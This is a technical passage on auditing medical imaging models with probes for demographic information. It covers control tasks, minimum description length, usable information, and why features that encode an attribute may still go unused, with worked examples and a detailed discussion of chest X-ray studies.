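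The same calculation makes datasets easier to compare. In a skin-disease model, Brown and colleagues found an age error of 9.58 years, between an upper bound of 13.29 and a lower bound of 7.32. This error is only about two years smaller than in the effusion model, but it lies 62% of the way from the upper bound to the lower bound.

*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome? (2021)* uses a simpler score for numerical targets. It divides the probe's error by the error of a probe trained on shuffled targets and subtracts the result from 1. A probe trained on shuffled ages could do little better than guess the average, so the effusion model would score about 1 − 11.9/13.6, or 12.5%. Even the network trained directly on age reaches only 53% on this scale, so a reader who saw only the 12.5% could underestimate how well the effusion model encodes age.

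For AUROC, the lower bound can be 0.5 or the label-only baseline. In the preprint, a DenseNet-121 trained directly on race reached 0.95 for Black patients, compared with 0.86 for the frozen disease model. The disease model's score is 80% of the way from 0.5 to 0.95, or 74% of the way if the range starts at the label-only score of 0.61. Equal steps in AUROC do not correspond to equal amounts of information, so neither figure is the percentage of the available information about race that the model holds.

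### The same features, four different scores

Zheng, Jacobs and Parekh (2024), in *Demographic Predictability in 3D CT Foundation Embeddings*, trained several kinds of probe on the same 1,408 frozen features from lung CT scans. Averaged over three race categories, the AUROC was 0.88 for logistic regression, 0.86 for another linear method, 0.79 for a random forest and 0.62 for a single decision tree. For sex, all four AUROCs were between 0.96 and 1. An auditor who had tried only the decision tree would have concluded that the features contain little information about race.

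The result for race also depended on the choice of measure. White patients supplied 94% of the test scans, and the logistic probe classified only 18% of the scans of Black patients correctly, although its AUROC for them was 0.86. Zheng and colleagues concluded that the features predict age and sex accurately but not race, though they noted that the small number of patients from other groups limited the test. The AUROC shows that the probe ranked the scans fairly well, but its default decision rule almost always favoured the largest group.

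No probe gives a definitive measure of the attribute information in a representation. Language model researchers have worked on this problem for longer than medical imaging researchers, and have proposed three ways to deal with it.

### Control tasks

A large enough probe can score well by memorising. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks, which assign each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "dog" might always be labelled a verb. These labels don't depend on grammar, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

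| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One much smaller hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and more than 20 on the random one, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Control tasks also distinguished ELMo's second layer, which had a selectivity of 31.4, from the untrained network, which had almost the same accuracy but a selectivity of 20.6.

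The method needs adapting for X-rays because patients, unlike words, should not appear in both the training and test sets. If auditors gave each patient a random label, every probe would score about 0.5 on new patients, whatever its capacity to memorise. The control labels therefore have to depend on something that appears in both sets. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers (2026)* does this for language models by shuffling the real labels only among internal states from the same position in a chain of reasoning. A probe trained on the shuffled labels can learn how they vary with position but nothing else about the states. Probes trained on the real labels beat these controls by an average AUROC of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another.

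In an X-ray audit, the equivalent is to shuffle the sex labels among patients with the same diagnosis. This preserves the link between sex and disease and breaks every other link between sex and the image. In the 70/30 example, the control probe could reach 0.70 by detecting disease, and the real probe's margin over it would measure what the features reveal about sex beyond its link with disease.

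*Understanding AI from the Inside (2026)*, a review of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the check on a probe's accuracy. The main objection comes from *Probing via Prompting (2022)*, which tested a prompt-based probe. The probe scored 74.48% on a random-label task, which would make it the least selective in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. Low selectivity may partly reflect the representation, because random labels are easier to learn from a representation that identifies each word clearly. This conflicts with the assumption behind control tasks that only the probe can supply those labels.

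### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure both how well a probe performs and how much effort it needs. If Alice and Bob both have every patient's features but only Alice knows the patients' sex, the description length is the number of bits she must send for Bob to recover every label. If they share a probe that gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and 0.15 bits at p = 0.9.

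Bob does not start with a trained probe, so its cost has to count too. In the version called online coding, Alice sends a first block of labels at full price. Both then train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(labels in each later block | the probe trained on all earlier blocks),

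where t₁ is the size of the first block and K is the number of categories. The table shows invented costs for 1,000 patients and two backbones.

| Patients | Backbone A, bits per patient | Backbone B, bits per patient |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 101–200 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 201–400 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 401–1,000 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Total | 410 bits | 570 bits |

Sex is easier to learn from A's features than from B's because a probe needs fewer patients to learn it, even if the final probes reach the same AUROC.

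On ELMo's first layer, Voita and Titov measured probe accuracies of 97.5% for real part-of-speech labels and 91.9% for random ones, with online codes of 96,000 and 515,000 bits respectively. On the bottom layer, which represents words without their context, the probe was more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones (96.3% against 93.7%), yet the real labels still had the shorter code (173,000 bits against 302,000). Code lengths also stayed stable across ten probe designs, while accuracy did not. *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification (2021)* applies the online code to demographic information in text classifiers.

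### Usable information

Control tasks and description length try to reduce the probe's influence on the result. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make it part of the definition. They first fix a family V of allowed predictors, for example all linear heads. The usable information that h contains about an attribute a is

I_V(h → a) = H_V(a) − H_V(a | h).

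The first term is the lowest average cross-entropy the family can reach without h, and the second is the lowest it can reach with h. With equal numbers of men and women, the first term is 1 bit. If the best linear head has an average loss of 0.4 bits, the linearly usable information about sex is 0.6 bits.

When V contains every possible predictor, the definition becomes mutual information, the standard measure of statistical dependence. The backbone computes h from the pixels, so h cannot have more mutual information with race than the X-ray does. By this measure, training cannot make race more available than it was in the image.

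Computation can increase usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains everything in the original but is useless to a reader until someone decrypts it. A backbone can similarly turn a faint pattern spread over thousands of pixels into a feature that a linear head can weight directly. Computation can also reduce usable information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information (2026)* points out that a highly non-linear encoding can have high mutual information with an attribute but little usable information about it.

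Auditors can use this definition to choose a probe. A linear probe is the right match for a linear main head. A more flexible probe measures what someone could extract by attaching a different head later, which matters more for privacy and for foundation models that many hospitals will adapt.

### Probe size, sample size and layer

It makes sense to start with a linear probe, then add one with a small hidden layer, and report both results. Hewitt and Liang found that using fewer hidden units and penalizing large weights could improve selectivity with little loss of accuracy. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not reliably improve it. The size of the probe does not always matter much. In Wang and colleagues' leakage test, accuracy was 68.8% with a one-layer classifier, 71.0% with two layers and 70.5% with four.

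A probe trained on too few patients understates how strongly the network encodes an attribute. Wang's four-layer classifier dropped to 68.5% with a quarter of the training data. Small test sets also make the estimate less certain. Jabbour and colleagues fine-tuned only the last layers of their networks on 1,296 chest X-rays and got an AUROC of 0.66 for race. The interval ran from 0.54 to 0.79, which is compatible with almost no encoding or a good deal of it. Gichoya and colleagues, who contrast this result with their own, suggest that the earlier training on other datasets lowered the score, but the small sample may also have contributed.

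Every backbone in a comparison needs the same probe, trained on the same patients. Plotting the score against the number of training patients also helps. Hewitt and Liang cite earlier work in which trained and untrained language networks looked almost equal when the probe had plentiful data, but the trained ones scored clearly higher when it had fewer examples.

The choice of layer also affects the result. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second, but less selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that first-layer probes rely more on recognising individual words. The last layer before the output remains the main one for an audit. A probe on an earlier layer can show where in the network the attribute becomes easier or harder to predict, provided the auditors compare it with a probe on the same layer of an untrained backbone.

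### A survey of 1.3 million tissue slides

The largest recent application is in pathology. Chen, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology*, studied 1,302,440 slides of stained tissue from 257,322 patients at Mount Sinai in New York. A frozen foundation model turned each small tile of a slide into 384 numbers, and a trainable head weighted and combined the tiles into one prediction per case. The head predicted sex best, with a mean AUROC of 0.828 across up to 25 organs, followed by age group at 0.733 and self-reported race at 0.662. The AUROC varied widely between organs. For sex, it was 0.970 in stomach tissue and 0.594 in the pancreas.

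Chen and colleagues used several of the checks described above. When they sampled each demographic group equally often when training the head, the averages fell only to 0.822, 0.726 and 0.644. When they grouped cases by the text of the diagnosis and measured the score within each group, it fell by about 0.01 for sex and race and 0.02 for age, so broad differences in diagnosis explain little of the result.

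Another of their comparisons shows how much the head's training can matter. When they trained it on sets containing one case from each demographic group, instead of on single cases, the mean AUROC for sex fell from 0.822 to 0.702, although the frozen features had not changed. Restricting each set to similar diagnoses lowered it by only another 0.005. If they had compared only single-case training with training on sets of similar diagnoses, they might have attributed the whole drop to diagnosis.

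The age result should be treated with some caution because Chen and colleagues split the data by case for age, so the same patient could appear in both the training and test sets. All their training schemes used the same backbone, so comparing them cannot show how much of the demographic information came from the backbone's pretraining.

### Counting detectors with ShortKit-ML

*ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source toolkit that runs more than 20 methods for detecting shortcuts, including linear and non-linear probes, and counts how many of them flag one. It defines a shortcut signal as dependence between the features and the attribute that remains once the disease label is known, so the definition already accounts for the label-only baseline. In this report's terms, such dependence shows that the features encode the attribute, but not that the network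 uses it.

Thirteen methods were tested on frozen features from CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. For sex, 6 to 8 of them flagged a group difference on CheXpert, depending on the backbone, and 5 or 6 did on MIMIC-CXR. However, three of the 13 also flagged a difference every time on artificial data that had none. Without those three, the counts for sex fall to 3 to 5 out of 10 on CheXpert and 2 or 3 out of 10 on MIMIC-CXR. For race, 3 or 4 of the same 10 methods flagged a difference on CheXpert, and 2 did on MIMIC-CXR.

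The probes detected sex but missed race, while a clustering method and several others flagged both. Cajas and colleagues infer that the networks encode race in a more scattered or non-linear way, and warn that an audit based on linear probes could miss it. This is possible, but the evidence is thin. A frequency test that often raised a flag also flagged every null dataset once the features had 512 dimensions, and some networks in the study have more. Linear probes found race in the frozen disease model of Banerjee and colleagues and in the CT features of Zheng and colleagues, both with far more training images than the roughly 1,500 to 2,000 samples in this study. The toolkit's probes may have missed race because the samples were small or the cut-off was high.

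The toolkit treats a probe accuracy of 70% as a sign of high risk, though Cajas and colleagues say this cut-off may need adjusting for each field. When groups differ in size, accuracy can pass 70% even if the representation doesn't encode the attribute. On CheXpert, for example, a head that always predicts "White" passes it. The toolkit therefore also compares probe accuracy with an empirical chance level.

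Counting how many methods flag an attribute discards the size of each effect. Within every backbone, the same methods flagged age and race, although the two attributes divide patients very differently. Cajas and colleagues attribute this to the yes-or-no thresholds. On artificial data, they eliminated false alarms by requiring at least 7 of 12 methods to agree. Sex in MIMIC-CXR would not meet that requirement, even though a probe on one backbone predicted it almost perfectly, with an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false positives) of 0.990 out of 1.

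## Why attribute information can be present but unused

The main head and a frozen probe take the same features as input, but each combines them with its own weights, so most of what the representation contains may have no effect on the main output.

### One output depends on one direction

A linear main head computes w·h + b from the representation h, then converts the result to a score between 0 and 1. If h changes by d, w·h + b changes by w·d. When d is at right angles to w, w·d is zero, so the score stays the same however large d is.

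Suppose there are only two features, with w = (3, 4), h = (2, 1) and b = 0. The disease score is 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10. Adding d = (4, −3) to h gives (6, −2), and the disease score is still 18 − 8 = 10, but the score from an attribute head with weights u = (4, −3) rises from 5 to 30.

With 1,024 features, 1,023 independent directions are at right angles to w. Glocker and colleagues trained their networks to detect 14 conditions at once, but those 14 outputs depend on at most 14 directions, leaving at least 1,010 that affect none of them. If the attribute's direction were unrelated to w, the two would probably be nearly at right angles, because the cosine of the angle between two random directions in 1,024 dimensions is typically about 1/√1,024, or 0.03.

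Training does little to remove information about sex from the components of h at right angles to w. With cross-entropy, the gradient of the disease loss with respect to h is (p − y)w, where p is the predicted probability and y the label. This gradient lies along w for every patient, so the loss doesn't directly push the backbone to change those components. They can still change, because each backbone weight affects many features and because w itself turns during training, but removing information about sex from them would not lower the loss.

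### Three ways for two tasks to share features

Glocker and colleagues illustrate the possibilities with blue and orange points drawn as crosses or circles. Each point has two features, x₁ and x₂, and the main task is to tell the colours apart.

- *Separate features.* Colour depends only on x₁ and shape only on x₂. A backbone trained on colour may keep only x₁, and a probe for shape then fails.
- *Shared features, combined differently.* Both tasks need x₁ and x₂ but weight them differently. A probe for shape succeeds, although knowing the shape does not help with the colour.
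- *Correlated outputs.* The combination that separates the colours also separates the shapes, at least partly. A probe for shape succeeds, and the colour output may depend on shape.

A frozen probe cannot distinguish shared features from correlated outputs because it succeeds in both cases. Glocker and colleagues therefore call a positive result necessary but not sufficient for showing that the network uses the attribute information. They consider a disease detector potentially safe if it only shares features with the attribute, but advise against using the detector if its output is correlated with an attribute that should play no part in the diagnosis.

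### Perfect encoding with independent outputs

Suppose the main head and a probe share two features, h₁ and h₂, which are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Patients have the disease if h₁ + h₂ is positive, and they belong to group 1 if h₁ − h₂ is positive. A main head with weights (1, 1) then detects the disease perfectly, and a probe with weights (1, −1) identifies the group perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.

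The covariance of the two scores is

Cov(h₁ + h₂, h₁ − h₂) = Var(h₁) − Var(h₂) = 1 − 1 = 0.

The two scores are jointly normal, so they are independent if their covariance is zero. Half of each group has the disease, and the disease scores have the same distribution in both groups.

| h₁ | h₂ | Disease score | Attribute score | Disease | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | Yes | 1 |
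| 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 | Yes | 0 |
| −1 | −2 | −3 | 1 | No | 1 |
| −2 | −1 | −3 | −1 | No | 0 |

Swapping a patient's two features moves the patient to the other group and leaves the disease score unchanged.

The sum of the two features contains no information about their difference, but an auditor who examined the features one at a time would wrongly conclude that the two tasks rely on the same evidence. Both heads give both features weights of the same size, and the sign of h₁ alone is enough to guess either the disease or the group correctly for 75% of patients.

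### When right angles are not enough

The weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but the result also depended on the two features having equal variances. In general, if Σ is the covariance matrix, which lists the variance of every feature and the covariance of every pair, then

Cov(w·h, u·h) = wᵀΣu.

Suppose h₁ has variance 4 instead of 1. Then wᵀΣu = 4 − 1 = 3. Each score has variance 4 + 1 = 5, so their correlation is 3/5 = 0.6. Two normal variables with mean 0 and correlation ρ have the same sign with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, which here is 0.70. The disease score is now positive for 70% of group 1 and 30% of group 0, although the weights have not changed.

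Conversely, with these variances, a probe with weights (1, −4) is not at right angles to the main head, but its scores are uncorrelated with the main head's because wᵀΣu = 4 − 4 = 0.

This happens because the probe's weights, u = (1, −1), do not point in the direction in which the groups differ on average, which is Σu = (4, −1). Moving a patient's features along u leaves the disease score unchanged, but moving them along Σu, towards a typical patient of the other group, changes it. Whether the head "uses" the attribute can therefore depend on what is held fixed as the attribute varies, and anyone who erases an attribute from the features has to make that choice.

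Auditors should therefore compute the correlation between the two heads' scores on test patients instead of measuring the angle between the weights. Even this correlation does not settle whether the disease head uses the attribute. If the disease is more common in one group, a perfect detector's output will correlate with group membership. In the earlier example where breast tissue hides fluid, the disease head adds a term for sex that cancels the deficit, so its scores depend on sex without being correlated with it.

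### Experiments in which the attribute could not help

With real X-rays, nobody knows for certain which features a disease depends on, so researchers have built datasets in which one property is useless for the main task by design.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, did this for language. Their main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. From a standard collection of about 393,000 sentence pairs, they selected 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. A network trained on these pairs cannot use tense to choose an answer, because tense never varies. They froze the trained network and trained a probe to tell past from present tense in new sentences. For comparison, they trained a second network on an equally large random sample of the original pairs. They repeated the experiment for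 whether the subject and the object were singular or plural. The table gives the probe's accuracy for one of their network designs, where chance is 50%.

| Property | Varied in training (%) | Constant in training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 |

Most of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been trained earlier on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, the accuracy for tense fell from 82% to 61% on the full dataset. But even with random vectors, accuracy was almost the same whether tense had varied in training (63.8%) or not (63.1%). However, their automatic rule for labelling tense agreed with the established labels only 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably remained in the "constant" data.

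Ravichander and colleagues avoid this problem with an artificial task. Their network had to decide whether two strings of the letters a and b began with the same letter. They inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings, after the first letter. The c was irrelevant to the task, yet a probe could tell which strings contained it with accuracy well above chance. Smaller networks did the task equally well but encoded less about the c, so spare capacity may partly explain why useless information survives.

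Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found a similar pattern in images. They generated pictures of objects that varied independently in shape, texture and colour, and trained each network to recognise one of these properties. Linear probes could decode all three even from untrained networks. Training made the relevant property easier to decode and the other two harder, but probes still decoded both above chance. So training removes some irrelevant information, and a probe score below that of an untrained backbone suggests that training has partly suppressed the attribute.

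In another experiment, two properties each predicted the label perfectly, so a network could have relied on either. After training, one was always much easier to decode than the other. Colour was easier to decode than shape, and shape was easier than texture, the same order as in the untrained networks. The less decodable property was sometimes harder to decode than before training, although it predicted every label. A correlation between an attribute and a disease therefore does not guarantee that a network will learn to rely on the attribute, or even encode it well.

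The closest parallel to an X-ray audit uses synthetic brain scans. *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence* (2023) describes a tool that creates these scans by deforming an average brain. Deforming the whole brain makes each simulated subject unique, and local deformations represent the disease and a second trait that stands in for a source of bias. Researchers can generate the same subjects with the trait in a different part of the brain, or without it, and train identical networks on each version.

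*Where, why, and how is bias learned in medical image analysis models?* (2024) used synthetic brain scans to measure how strongly each layer of a disease classifier encoded simulated traits. The traits were encoded throughout the network, but stronger encoding did not necessarily mean the classifier used them as a shortcut. When several traits were present, those that changed the brightness of the image influenced shortcut learning more than those that changed the brain's shape. This is stronger evidence than a probe on a hospital dataset can give because the researchers knew what they had put into the images. But the simulated traits are far simpler than the effects of sex or age on a real scan.

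### Skewed training data makes the attribute useful

In these experiments, using the attribute often would not have improved the network's predictions. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, created the opposite situation by selecting training patients so that everyone with the diagnosis was one sex and everyone without it was the other. In the test set, diagnosis and sex were uncorrelated. The researchers compared these models with others trained on a similar number of patients without the skew. The table shows the AUROC for the diagnosis.

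| Patients | Diagnosis | Trained without skew | Trained with skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | Heart failure | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Pneumonia | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| CheXpert | Pneumonia | 0.82 | 0.63 |

In a further experiment by Jabbour and colleagues on the Michigan patients, the skewed model's "heart failure" output mainly detected the patient's sex. It predicted heart failure with an AUROC of 0.59 and sex with an AUROC of 0.92. Sex and heart failure were uncorrelated in the test set, so a perfect heart failure detector would have scored 0.5 for sex.

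This result is stronger evidence that the network uses sex than any probe score, because it concerns the disease output itself and not a new head trained to predict sex. However, the skew was so extreme that diagnosis and sex coincided in every training case, so the labels did not indicate which one the network should predict. Skewing the training data by pacemaker instead of sex did not lower performance, though few patients had a pacemaker and the estimate was uncertain.

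Weaker correlations can have the same effect. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* studied photoacoustic imaging, which makes images from the sound that tissue emits when a laser heats it. The researchers varied the correlation between arterial disease in the legs and the device used for the scan. If both devices and both diagnoses were equally common, a correlation of −0.5 would mean that 25% of the patients on one device were ill and 75% on the other. A classifier trained on data with this correlation did well on test sets where the correlation was similar or stronger, but its AUROC fell sharply on the others. A classifier trained without the correlation performed about equally well on every test set.

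How much a network relies on a feature depends on how easy the feature is to detect, as well as on how well it correlates with the label. Hermann and Lampinen trained small networks on strings of 32 binary digits. Half of the digits held an easy feature, which a linear head could compute, and the other half held a difficult one, which required a non-linear combination. The networks relied more on the easy feature even when it matched the label 80% of the time and the difficult one matched it 90% of the time. Sex is easy to detect in chest X-rays, where Jabbour and colleagues predicted it with an AUROC of at least 0.96 in all three datasets. A network may therefore rely more on sex than on a subtle sign of disease, even when the sign is the better predictor.

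The same experiment suggests when a probe's success is evidence that the network uses a feature. Probes could decode the easy feature even when it was useless for the label, but they could reliably decode the difficult one only when the network was using it. If probes can already decode an attribute from an untrained backbone, a good probe score is weak evidence of use. If they can decode it only from the trained backbone, auditors have more reason to suspect that training on the main task built the feature. This isn't proof, because the backbone could have built the feature for some other purpose.

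### Use that a probe misses

Glocker and colleagues compare a frozen probe to a diagnostic test with "100% sensitivity but unknown specificity". The sensitivity claim holds for an ideal probe applied to all of h, but a real probe can miss information that affects the output.

A linear probe can miss an attribute that is encoded non-linearly, even when the main head is linear and its outputs differ by group. Suppose h has one feature with a mean of 0 in both groups and a standard deviation of 1 in group A and 2 in group B. A linear probe has an AUROC of 0.5, because neither group tends to have higher values. But a main head that flags every patient whose feature exceeds 1 would flag 16% of group A and 31% of group B. A probe that also received the square of the feature would reach an AUROC of 0.70.

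Making the probe more complex brings back the risk that it learns the task by itself. *Pareto Probing* (2020) treats accuracy and simplicity as competing goals and argues that a method that ignores the trade-off is easy to game. Added complexity may not help much, since non-linear probes in Hermann and Lampinen's experiment recovered the difficult feature little better than linear ones.

A head can treat groups differently by relying on a proxy only loosely related to the attribute. Suppose a hospital uses a portable X-ray machine for 60% of patients in group B and 40% in group A, and the main head adds 2 to the log-odds of disease for every portable scan. If the representation encodes which machine was used but nothing else about the group, the probe's AUROC is 0.6 × 0.6 + ½ × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.60. Auditors might dismiss such a low score, even though the machine alone raises the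 average log-odds in group B by 0.4 relative to group A.

Real attributes overlap in this way. Jabbour and colleagues predicted from MIMIC-CXR images whether patients had Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, with an AUROC of 0.70. Age alone gave the same AUROC, so the network may have been detecting only age. The predictions of a disease head that relied on age would also differ by insurance, even if no feature in h were specific to insurance. Whether this counts as using insurance is partly a matter of definition, but the effect on patients would be the same either way.

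The probe tests only the last layer of features, and the network may have used the attribute before that. In the breast-tissue example, an early layer could add the one-unit correction for women and pass on only the corrected measure of shadow. That measure has the same distribution in both sexes, so no probe on the last layer can recover sex. But if the early layer misclassified a man as a woman, his disease score would rise. At a hospital that positioned patients in a way that removed the original deficit, the correction would make every woman's score one unit too high. So if h contains no information about the attribute, the main head can't be using it, but earlier layers still may be.

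In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) avoid having to choose a layer by comparing which parts of the image matter to different models. They divide the images into regions and rank the regions by their estimated contribution to the output of each of three models: the model under audit, a disease model trained on data balanced by the attribute, and a model trained to predict the attribute. If the audited model's ranking resembles the attribute model's in ways that the balanced model's ranking does not explain, they infer a shortcut.

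Achara and colleagues found that their measures changed with the strength of the association in the training data, including in tests on chest X-rays with effusion and sex. They describe this evidence as correlational. Two models can depend on the same region for different reasons, just as two heads can combine the same features differently. The balanced model helps account for this overlap, but it must itself be free of the shortcut.

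### Whether unused information still matters

If no one modifies a disease detector, information at right angles to its weight vector w has no effect on its scores. But other developers may reuse the backbone with a new head, which can use that information.

Jabbour and colleagues, for example, trained a backbone first on the two public X-ray collections and then to detect pneumonia in Michigan patients, without deliberately skewing the data by sex. They then froze the backbone and trained a new last layer to detect heart failure, using the patients for whom sex and heart failure coincided. The new output predicted heart failure with an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the fully trained network, but with only 111 test patients the confidence intervals overlapped. It still predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.84. Training on pneumonia labels had done little to favor features for sex, but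 the backbone's representation contained information about sex, and training 1,024 new weights was enough for the output to use it.

Fine-tuning gives the network more freedom to learn the attribute as a shortcut. As Jabbour and colleagues fine-tuned more of the backbone on the skewed data, the AUROC for the diagnosis fell. It recovered for some attributes when they fine-tuned the whole network, possibly because the fully fine-tuned network needed longer to learn the shortcut.

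A change in the patients or images can make the disease score correlate with the group, even without retraining. In the worked example, the score was independent of the group at a hospital where both features had a variance of 1, but became correlated with it at a second hospital, where h₁ had a variance of 4. If the disease really is more common in group 1 at the second hospital, the scores may still be right. If the extra variance comes from a different scanner, the scores are wrong more often, and the errors differ between the groups. An audit at the first hospital could not have revealed this. Cajas and colleagues also found differences between hospitals. Among patients with the "no finding" label, one of their 13 methods flagged sex in CheXpert and five did in MIMIC-CXR, which they think may reflect differences in the patients, the labelling or how the hospitals took the images.

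*An intentional approach to managing bias in embedding models* recommends that general-purpose features keep as much of the original information as possible, including sensitive attributes, because removing those attributes can create "a veneer of technical neutrality" while the finished system remains biased or performs poorly. Instead of removing them, developers should test each model they build on the features.

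The breast-tissue example supports this view, since a head without access to sex would miss more effusions in women. The argument's weakness is that it depends on every later user running those tests. These users will often find attribute information in the features they receive. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that the frozen features of disease models for X-rays, eye images and skin images contain substantial information about age, race and sex.

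## Comparing single-task and multitask models in chest X-rays

Glocker and colleagues went beyond a frozen probe by training a second network to predict disease, sex and race together, then comparing it with a network trained on disease alone. They reasoned that if a patient's race directly affects the disease output, training with race labels should help the network detect disease, and the features for race and disease should point in similar directions.

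### Data and models

The researchers sampled 127,118 scans of 42,884 patients from CheXpert and 183,207 scans of 43,209 patients from MIMIC-CXR. They trained a DenseNet-121 on each collection and focused on two of its 14 outputs, "pleural effusion" and "no finding", which never apply to the same scan. The multitask model also had a head for sex and one for race (White, Asian or Black). For each model, they chose the threshold that gave a false positive rate of 0.20 across all test patients and measured each group's error rates at that threshold.

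### Error rates before and after resampling

The disease-only models ranked patients about equally well in every racial group, but their error rates differed between groups. Glocker and colleagues then built a second test set by drawing scans at random, with replacement, until the racial groups were the same size and matched in age and disease frequency. The table shows the false positive rates.

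| Output | Collection | White, original | Black, original | White, resampled | Black, resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No finding | CheXpert | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| No finding | MIMIC-CXR | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Effusion | CheXpert | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Effusion | MIMIC-CXR | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

Matching groups on age can remove a gap in their error rates. Suppose a model wrongly clears 30% of sick patients under 60 and 15% of older ones, whatever their race. If 60% of the sick patients in one group are under 60, that group's false positive rate for "no finding" is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.24. If only 30% are under 60 in another group, its rate is 0.195. Matching on age makes the two rates equal, but the patients are no better off. Black patients in both collections are younger on average, and if age explains the gap, the model still wrongly clears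 a larger share of sick Black patients.

The gap for effusion mostly remained after resampling. On CheXpert, the model was also less accurate for Black patients (AUROC 0.85) than for White patients (0.87). On MIMIC-CXR, the AUROC was slightly higher for Black patients (0.90 against 0.89), so the gap there comes from where the threshold is set.

Resampling can also create gaps between groups. In the original CheXpert test set, the true positive rate for "no finding" was 0.79 for both sexes. After resampling, it was 0.78 for women and 0.82 for men.

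Glocker and colleagues also tested each model on the other collection and found that the gaps hardly changed. They concluded that the gaps may come from the make-up of the test sets rather than from bias in the models. But effusion is rarer in Black patients than in White patients in both collections (33% against 41% in CheXpert and 16% against 27% in MIMIC-CXR), so a model could learn from either one to give Black patients lower scores.

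By Bayes' rule, the difference in base rates corresponds to a shift of 0.34 in log-odds in CheXpert and 0.66 in MIMIC-CXR. A model that learned to adjust for this difference from MIMIC-CXR should therefore lower Black patients' scores about twice as much as one that learned to do so from CheXpert. But the model trained on MIMIC-CXR had the smaller gap in false positive rates between White and Black patients on both test sets (0.03 versus 0.05 on CheXpert, and 0.07 versus 0.08 on MIMIC-CXR). This rough comparison suggests that a learned adjustment for race is not the main cause of the gaps.

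### Frozen probes on four backbones

Glocker and colleagues next trained race probes on four frozen backbones. One had random weights, and another had been trained only on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The other two had been trained to detect disease, one on all patients and one on White patients only. The table gives the AUROC on CheXpert for each racial group against the other two, with two fully trained race classifiers for comparison.

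| Backbone | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| ImageNet | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Disease, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Race only | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Disease, sex and race jointly | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The model trained only on White patients could not have learned a correlation between race and disease, yet its scores are within 0.01 of those for the model trained on all patients. The ImageNet backbone scored almost as high without any training on X-rays. A score of about 0.78 is therefore not evidence that a network has learned to link race with disease.

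The results for sex were similar. The AUROC was 0.91 to 0.95 for the disease model trained on all patients, 0.91 to 0.93 for the ImageNet backbone, and 0.82 to 0.87 for random weights. Compared with ImageNet, disease training on MIMIC-CXR raised the race scores for White and Black patients by 0.03 and lowered the score for Asian patients by 0.02.

According to the preprint of the study, *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2021), the disease models started from the ImageNet weights. They may therefore have kept features that already separated the racial groups. Testing whether disease labels alone produce such features would require training a disease model from scratch, with random starting weights. The disease head could also give weight to the inherited features, so the probes do not rule out that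 it uses race.

### Why the disease accuracy did not change

Joint training barely affected disease detection. On CheXpert, the AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.86 for both "no finding" and effusion. On MIMIC-CXR, it stayed at 0.85 for "no finding" and 0.90 for effusion. Glocker and colleagues suggested that race and sex may not be informative for detecting disease in this setting.

They also considered that the disease-only model might already recognise race and sex. The extra labels would then add no information, which would also leave its accuracy unchanged. They argued that, in that case, a probe on the disease-only model should predict race and sex about as well as the multitask model does. But the probe's AUROC was lower by about 0.17 for race and 0.07 for sex.

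The reply shows that the disease-only model does not encode race as fully as it could, at least not in a form that a linear head can use. But a model can exploit race without recognising it almost perfectly, and a partial signal may already provide most of the benefit. The reply is weaker for sex, because the probe already averaged about 0.93 and had little room to improve.

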